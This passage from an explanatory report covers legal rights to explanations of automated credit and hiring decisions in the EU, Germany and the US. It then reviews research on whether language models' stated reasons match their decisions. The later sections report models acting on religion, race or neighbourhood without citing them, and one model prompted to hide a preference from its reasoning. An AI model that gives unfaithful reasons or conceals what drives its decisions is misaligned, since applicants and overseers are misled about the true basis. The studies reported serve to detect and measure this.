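Some laws require more than a list of the factors behind a decision, such as an account of how the model works, human review, a chance to contest the result, or an independent audit. The best evidence that such laws can change a model comes from Germany, where the main credit bureau replaced a score based on about 250 pieces of data with one that people can add up themselves. There is little sign that refused applicants have had decisions reversed, and several of the laws are too new to judge.

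| Law | What it adds to a list of factors | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Account of the logic, human review, right to contest | Significant decisions made solely by automated processing |
| Section 37a (Germany) | Weights of the main criteria, banned inputs | Scores used in such decisions |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Account of the AI system's role | Harmful decisions based on certain high-risk systems |
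| California's 2025 rules | Notice before use, account of the logic, opt-out or human appeal | Important decisions with little human involvement |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Correction of data, human appeal | Adverse decisions in which AI was a substantial factor |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published audit by an outsider | Automated tools used in hiring and promotion |

### What European law gives a refused applicant

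Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, deal with automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

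Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

American applicants have no comparable right to a human review. But the American duty to notify applicants is not limited to automated decisions, and applicants receive the notice without asking for it. In Europe, applicants have to know they have a right to a review and request one.

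The regulation's effect on models was uncertain from the start. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the regulation would create such a right and could force a complete overhaul of widely used algorithms. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not get a chance to interpret Article 22 until December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

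### When a score is itself a decision

That case involved SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany. A woman asked it to explain her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

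The CJEU ruled in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic. The bank might have had to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

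The ruling made this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. The referring court doubted that Germany's existing scoring law satisfied the second exception, so the ruling put pressure on German legislators as well as on SCHUFA.

### What must a company explain?

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. But when she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It added that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

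An expert for the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025) requires a company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a form that person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

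To follow this suggestion, a lender could tell the car loan applicant who was 15 points short that she would have been approved with full points for debt relative to income. This is much closer to recourse than just naming the factor. However, many changes might have reversed the refusal, and the judges did not say which ones a company should describe.

The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful to the method used. If the Austrian company had rated the customer using one profile and sent her another, it had to explain the difference.

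She would struggle to check its answer by herself, but the ruling on trade secrets helps. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

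### Winning an explanation can take years

The woman in the SCHUFA case applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA rated her at 85.96 per cent, which the lender treated as "significantly increased to high risk", although her file contained no missed payments. In November 2025, more than seven years after she applied, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain her score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

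The court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence, explain why they predict repayment, and show how changes to her data would alter the score. SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula. The court let the regulator choose how to enforce the ruling, which could still be appealed.

The Austrian customer had also won early, in 2019. The company gave her nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had already done enough. More than five years passed before the CJEU ruled. Both women won a right to an explanation, but neither ruling made the lender or the phone company reconsider.

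Other people have failed to get the scoring logic because they could not show that a score had decided anything. In *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München II found no automated decision under Article 22, and so no right to the scoring logic. It also accepted the defendant's trade secret claim.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier to prove in October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man whose probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in scores SCHUFA sent to the same bank. SCHUFA's letter did not explain the difference. The judges held that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sends a score can be enough to link the two, and that explanations must be understandable. But they overturned the lower court's judgments and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft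 über Schufa-Score* (2026).

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns that the rulings set a dangerous course. If the right applies only after a refusal, someone who wants to check their score before applying for a loan may have to rely on what SCHUFA chooses to publish.

A few claimants have won money. A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

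### A score people can add up

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score with a maximum of 999. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the score has twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points.

| Record of missed payments | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 264 |
| Problem just resolved | 100 |
| Resolved one year ago | 135 |
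| Resolved two years ago | 152 |

Someone who has just paid off an overdue debt can see that the debt lowered their score by 164 points and that they will regain 52 of those points after two years. An American notice would probably give only "late payments" as the reason for the lower score.

SCHUFA changed the model as well as the documents. It expected 83 per cent of consumers to stay in the same risk class, 9 per cent to move up and 8 per cent to move down. Some of those who moved will presumably get a different answer from lenders.

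Huertas argues that the CJEU's rulings made SCHUFA's old approach untenable. SCHUFA's own explanation is that its previous scores dated from 2016, consumers' habits had changed, and people wanted more transparency and control over their data. When it announced the new score in April 2025, two months after the Austrian ruling, business customers could already test it. Most of the development must therefore have happened before that ruling, so the 2023 ruling is the more likely influence. The law cannot fully explain the change, because SCHUFA published every point value, which is much more than the Wiesbaden court later required.

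Even so, this is stronger evidence than any from the United States that a duty to explain can constrain a model. SCHUFA lost a case about explanation and then dropped most of its inputs. Amoco and Earnest each dropped one or two variables, in cases that were mainly about discrimination.

Most businesses were slow to adopt the new score. SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25 per cent of its score customers were using it, including eight of the 100 largest. It expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. A person can therefore calculate her new score correctly and a business can still refuse her based on an old one.

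Lenders may also add opaque models of their own. Huertas warns that twelve criteria may predict repayment less well than 250, and that lenders might need other data or internal models to compensate. SCHUFA says that its customers' tests confirmed the score's accuracy. If lenders do add models, part of the decision will move from SCHUFA's publicly readable score to models that only the lender can read.

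### Complaints about a transparent score

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes selected complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026, so it cannot show how common the problems are. One man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts was unhappy with a score of 695. Others objected that they lost points for moving house, or for switching to a cheaper bank or phone company. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of being young as a risk.

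Some of these people understood the criteria and thought them unreasonable. A typical American notice gives an applicant less to object to. SCHUFA says it is working on the problem of people losing points for switching providers, so publishing the criteria may lead to further changes.

Correcting an individual score seems harder. One person could get the age of his address corrected only by paying for an official certificate. Another asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. Some consumers also felt they had to stay with their providers to protect their scores, which could cost them money without making them any more likely to repay a loan.

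### Banning a factor instead of disclosing it

Under Germany's old law, a company could use address data in a score if it told the person first and also used other data. The new law, section 37a of the federal data protection act, took effect on 20 November 2026 and bans address data from these scores altogether. Its text appears in a parliamentary committee report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

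It also bans age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin. (Huertas lists the consumer's age among SCHUFA's twelve criteria, but Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA denies using it.) On request, a company that produces scores must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how informative the score is about the person, and who received it. The person may contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide.

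A ban like this constrains models directly, without relying on lenders to feel embarrassed or applicants to notice something odd in a letter. But it can remove useful information. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the draft had no exception for address data and argued that it would not provide legal certainty.

The ban applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), which Germany's data protection authorities published six days after the ban took effect. The guidance adds that companies using scores in other ways should take the banned inputs into account when they judge whether their processing is lawful. A lender that gives a loan officer real discretion might therefore avoid the outright ban.

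The section has been in force for a few weeks, and there is no record yet of it changing any decisions. One early question will be whether how long someone has lived at an address counts as address data, since consumers complained that moving house lowered their scores.

### Newer rights in Europe and the United States

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. This right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

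The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. In credit, it should therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, because the GDPR may not cover that case.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the provisions to postpone. If the right applies before those duties do, people could ask for explanations before organisations have to keep all the records that would support them. The right is too new to have shown any effect.

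California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a system makes decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or finance with little or no human involvement. A business must tell people before it uses such a system and, on request, explain the system's logic and the outcome. It must also let them opt out, though in many cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The rules will do little for most people who are refused loans, because the state's privacy act exempts much of the information that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws cover.

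Colorado's 2024 act required more than a credit notice does. After an adverse decision, a company would have had to state the principal reasons and how the AI system contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and proposals to replace the act followed. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what its supporters wanted than of what companies must do now. Neither state's law has a track record that would show whether decisions changed.

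### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit that compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit summary that Local Law 144 requires resembles the targeted summary that Blattner and colleagues recommend, but their proposal would also let a regulator reject a model. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a large disparity and keep using the tool.

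Most employers published neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. Employers with bad results might also prefer to post nothing, in which case the published results would be better than those of the typical tool.

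The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

O'Shaughnessy describes three parts of accountability: someone provides information, a forum judges it, and consequences follow. Local Law 144 was weak on all three, because most employers provided nothing, the city checked little, and a bad audit had no automatic consequence. These counts don't show whether any employer changed its tool or hired different people because of an audit.

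### The case for a lighter duty

An American adverse action notice is short and cheap, and it does not require a lawsuit. European rights depend on people asking, and few may do so. In the 1991 US study, fewer than 8 per cent of refused applicants requested their credit report. O'Shaughnessy notes a wider criticism that explanations can shift the burden of getting redress onto individuals. That burden can be heavy, as it was for a woman who spent seven years in dispute over a €5,000 loan.

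Stricter laws may also achieve less than they seem to. FICO's scorecards are about as compact as SCHUFA's, though no law required FICO to explain their logic. If the goal is a short list of sensible criteria, commercial pressure and a modest notice may be enough. A simpler score can also hurt good borrowers if it predicts less accurately.

This argument is strongest for mistakes in a credit file, where a plain reason sent to everyone is likely to help more people than a detailed account sent to a few. It is weaker for the design of the model, since FICO has kept its points secret for decades, while SCHUFA published its own within three years of losing in court. The European rules also let a regulator or court see information the company would rather hide, and a refused applicant needs that check if the stated reasons are false.

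Combining the two kinds of duty would take little extra work for a points-based score. A lender that subtracts points to choose its reasons already knows how many points the applicant lost for each factor, and it could print those numbers on the notice. Competitors would learn something about the model, and some applicants would try to game it, but SCHUFA has decided to accept both risks.

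## What happens when a language model makes the decision?

A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can take in a whole loan application and return a decision with a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons are easier to read than a list of reason codes, but experiments on loans and hiring have found that they often omit something that changed the decision. They still help an outsider predict how the model will treat similar cases, but only modestly. A lender can write its criteria into the model's instructions, which changes some decisions but not always in the intended direction.

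### Why the credit method breaks down

A lender needs a fixed list of inputs to compute reasons from a credit model. A scorecard with five inputs can deduct points only for those five, so Regulation B's phrase "factors actually considered or scored" has a definite meaning.

A language model can also work from a fixed list of facts. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 21 facts about each borrower from the lending platform LendingClub and asked how likely the borrower was to repay. Estimating Shapley values then took about 440 model runs per application, which is slow but possible.

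The method fails when the application includes free text. Suppose an applicant attaches a letter explaining why she spent a year out of work. The model might respond to the gap, the explanation, her spelling or her name. Nobody has listed these as features, so the method has nothing to rank. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal, and few lenders would have a reason code for tone.

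A language model also writes its own reasons, but nothing forces that text to describe the computation behind the decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that "the text channel is not coupled to the computation channel".

If a model decides first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have affected the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The decision may or may not depend on that text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's answer can be fixed long before the reasoning ends.

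AlMarri and colleagues also asked their models which facts would help or hurt an applicant, and the answers often did not match the Shapley values. This mismatch is weak evidence about individual refusals, because in part of the test they asked about each fact in general, without showing the model an application.

### Changing one item

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without looking inside it. They make two versions of an application that differ in one item and run the model on both. If the decision changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention that item.

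In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, and neither response cited religion. The model treated the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem when it refused, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. A lender that turned the refusal into a notice would list "debt relative to income" as the reason, and readers would have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part.

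A single changed decision proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many applications. These results for 1,000 applications are invented.

| | Approved in version B | Refused in version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved in version A** | 600 | 60 |
| **Refused in version A** | 25 | 315 |

The model approves 66 per cent of applications in version A and 62.5 per cent in version B. Its decision differs between versions in 85 pairs, with 60 approved only in version A and 25 only in version B. If the changed sentence made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers then read the model's reasons in the 85 pairs. If the reasons cite religion in only ten of them, they have left out something that affected the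 model's decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as unmentioned if the model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

The test finds only factors that somebody thinks to change. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to suggest factors and rewrite the applications. They discarded 42 per cent of the suggested factors because the rewritten sentences could convey more than intended. A refused applicant can't run the test unless the lender lets her submit altered applications.

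### Experiments on loans and jobs

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions, and all seven responded to factors that did not appear in their reasoning. In the loan task, five of the seven favoured women, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. About a third of the effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real.

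*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons more closely in a mortgage experiment. The researchers took 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, placing the same applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. Four small models then approved or refused each version and chose reasons from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report to the government.

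The table gives some of the larger differences. The rows about reasons cover only applicants whom the model refused in both versions.

| Model and applicants | Outcome | Original neighbourhood | Mostly white neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Hispanic areas of New York | Refused | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Hispanic areas of New York | Reason: collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama Open Finance, Black areas of Georgia | Reason: credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
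| Mistral, Hispanic areas of New York | Reason: other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The loan was the same share of the home's value in both versions, yet Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for the original neighbourhood. The applications contained no credit history, so a refusal that cited it was unfaithful under any definition.

Mistral refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but gave applicants in the original neighbourhoods more reasons, and vaguer ones. An examiner who counted only refusals would have missed this difference. It is roughly the reverse of what can happen with two scorecards, which can refuse different people while producing identical letters.

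A large lender would be unlikely to choose models this small, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format the developers had trained them on. The applications also omitted credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Each prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a careful lender would leave out.

In hiring, several studies found differences in the other direction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that leading models chose Black and female candidates for interview more often, by up to 12 percentage points, once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Some models responded to a college affiliation even when the résumé had no name. In their written reasoning, the models justified these decisions in neutral terms.

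The group a model favours can also change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those from OpenAI favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024. By 2026 there was no significant gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) attributed such preferences partly to alignment training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, and found that the same training disadvantaged disabled candidates. A lender or employer that switches to a newer model therefore can't rely on tests of the old one.

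Some reported gaps may be noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They had divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. But the range of six numbers is usually larger than the gap between two, so chance alone would give a ratio of about 2.25. After correcting this, they found only small effects in hiring, with names typical of white men scoring lowest.

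### Do models mention the hints they follow?

Another form of the test adds a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow such hints without mentioning them. Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

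In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test how often two reasoning models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

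These rates are approximate because someone has to judge what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. More than half of the final answers omitted the hint, but it was missing from both the reasoning and the answer in only 11.8 per cent of cases. If lending models behave similarly, the reasoning in a lender's records could include a factor that is missing from the applicant's letter. An applicant who sued might then learn more from those records than from the letter.

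*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one of its examples, a hint led the model to interpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which supported the hinted answer. The model may well have used that written interpretation to reach its answer, even though the interpretation came from the hint.

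The same could be true of the loan refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 may have refused because the sentence about religion made it judge the debt ratio more harshly. "Debt relative to income" would then be an accurate reason in one sense, but the applicant couldn't learn from it that someone with the same ratio and a different religion would get the loan.

### When stated reasons are informative

Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model, but they would keep it as an aid to communication and monitoring. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A decision to refuse credit based on a handful of figures may not be hard enough to require it.

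The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from a test of prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make yes-or-no judgments about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted how each model would judge a similar person, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of mistakes that the explanation removed:

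$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, the gain is 7/25, or 28 per cent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations were informative on average. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a related test that included human users in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

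Much of this gain remained when the explanations came from a different model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain for the leading model families was still between 28 and 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. But changing a person's race, sex or age in the income task did not make misleading explanations more common, so hidden social bias does not explain most of the failures.

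Models can also report how heavily they weigh a factor, which a lender's notice does not have to reveal. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat. The training examples showed only the choices. The weights the model later reported correlated at 0.54 with those it used, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without this training, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense could not explain the result. Training the model to report some characters' weights accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other characters.

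### Better training and checks inside the model

Developers can train a model to mention what influenced its answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would have answered without a hint. Before this training, the second model detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a hint changed the answer on one set of logic questions. Afterwards, it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Asking models for more faithful reasoning worked much less well.

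The gains were narrow. For ordinary variations on a question, the training improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points. It also did little for hints *against* an answer, which could be a serious weakness in refusal notices, because they list what counted against someone. The method does not discourage a model from following hints, so a lender could use it to get more honest reasons for the same decisions.

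Other researchers compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing, which maps how internal features contribute to an output, but notes that this takes a lot of computation for long reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the internal states and the text develop together and looks for patterns typical of unfaithful reasoning.

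Karvonen and Marks went further and edited the models' internal activity. They found one pattern that distinguished prompts about Black people from those about white people, and another that distinguished men from women, then set each to its midpoint while the model judged résumés. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. This is good evidence that the models had been using race and gender, even though their reasoning contained other grounds for the decisions. A lender that rents a model through a developer's website usually can't see or edit the model's internal activity, so it would need the developer's help to run this test.

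### Do written criteria change the decisions?

A lender can put its criteria in the prompt, the instructions given to the model. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by running the same mortgage applications with different prompts. In one version, they told the model to use only the application's financial characteristics and ignore the neighbourhood. In another, they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and said that any influence from the neighbourhood's demographics was illegal. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused applicants in the original neighbourhoods.

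| Model | No added instruction | Financial characteristics only | Fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The plain rule halved the gap for Llama 3.1 and barely changed it for two of the other models. A written criterion can therefore influence a model's decisions without fully controlling them. With the rule, Llama 3.1 also cited credit history more often in its reasons for applicants in the original neighbourhoods, although the applications still contained no credit history.

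A third instruction, which asked for fair decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, made the reasons vaguer. Applicants in the original neighbourhoods received the reason "other" significantly more often in 20 of 60 comparisons without the instruction and in 35 of 60 with it. An applicant can't act on "other", and it would hardly count as a specific reason under Regulation B.

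Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The models showed little bias in simple prompts. When the researchers added the company's name, its culture and a requirement to select only the top tenth of candidates, bias appeared despite the instructions. A lender that tests its criteria only on simple examples could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

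Criteria may work better if they tell the model what to look for instead of what to ignore. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared ways of asking a model to judge a résumé, including a pass-or-fail decision, a score, and a rubric that lists the qualifications to check. With the rubric, every model reliably detected the desirable qualifications that the researchers had added. A rubric also turns free text back into a fixed list. If the lender or employer combined the marks for each line with a simple formula, it could compute its reasons by subtraction, as for a scorecard. The applicant's name or tone might still affect the model's marks, so the input-change test would remain necessary.

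Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a prompt can also make a model follow a written criterion but give other reasons for its decisions. They instructed one of the Gemma models to favour or disfavour 20 characteristics, and in 40 of the 80 test cases they told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning. Their method detected 34 of these 40 secret preferences. It missed the other six because it mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the characteristic. An applicant would have to see the prompt or test the decisions to discover such a preference.

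None of these experiments tested a full set of criteria that a lender had published for applicants. A lender could test each criterion by deleting it from the prompt, rerunning a few thousand old applications, and counting how many more decisions change than when it reruns the original prompt. If almost no additional decisions change, publishing that criterion would tell applicants very little about how the lender decides.

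## Do published criteria bind the developers of frontier models?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish two kinds of criteria. A *model specification*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, describes how a model should behave. A *safety framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes which dangers would lead the developer to hold back a model or add safeguards.

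Newer models break their specifications less often than older ones, and in 2026 OpenAI delayed a model that reached a danger threshold the company had published. But developers write these criteria, can revise them, and usually judge their own compliance.

### Criteria that come before the model

A lender builds a model first and then describes its decisions in a notice, whereas a developer can write a specification first and train the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" that people outside the company can read.

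A refusal notice that does not match the lender's model is therefore wrong, but when a frontier model's behaviour does not match its specification, the fault is in the model. The developer should then retrain it or admit that it no longer wants the behaviour it specified. This means a specification could constrain a model much more directly than a notice does, provided that the training works and the developer would not have built the same model anyway.

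### Do models follow their specifications?

*SpecEval* (2025) was the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' specifications. It used one language model to write prompts testing each statement in a specification, and another to judge the tested model's answers. It tested 16 models, using 2,360 prompts that covered specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 per cent on Claude's constitution.

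Some of these statements are much easier to judge than others. Most people could agree on whether an answer contains extremist content, but under OpenAI's specification, models should also show empathy and "rational optimism", and a low score on those may reflect the judge's taste.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* looked for failures more aggressively. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated auditor then used long conversations to try to provoke each model into breaking a rule, and a separate search looked for failures that a single prompt could trigger. The researchers checked each suspected violation against the specification. The table shows violation rates for Anthropic's constitution.

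| Model | Special training on the constitution? | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 2.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | No | 12.4% |

More than half of the fall from 15.0 to 2.0 per cent had already happened by Sonnet 4.5, which did not have the special training, so other improvements must explain that part. The constitution may explain the rest, although Anthropic presumably changed other things about the later models too. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders cannot isolate the cause.

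Gemini's result also shows that a model could have a low violation rate even if the specification had not changed it. Google did not train Gemini to follow Anthropic's constitution, yet Gemini's violation rate was 12.4 per cent, lower than Sonnet 4's. Many of the constitution's rules, such as those against lying, are ones that any careful developer would want its model to follow.

OpenAI's models also improved. Their rate of Model Spec violations fell from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Versions of Claude conducted the audits and helped review the results, so they may have missed failings that they share with the Claude models under test.

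OpenAI reported lower compliance with the Model Spec in its own tests: 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are compatible with the outside researchers' results, because OpenAI tested for ideal behaviour, including tone and personality, while the researchers counted broken rules. OpenAI's figures suggest that most of the progress came with GPT-5.

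### Rules that conflict

If a specification supports two opposite answers, it cannot settle how a model should behave. For example, a user might ask for help persuading an elderly parent to sell the family home. One principle might require the model to respect the user's goals and another to protect the parent, and the specification might not rank the two.

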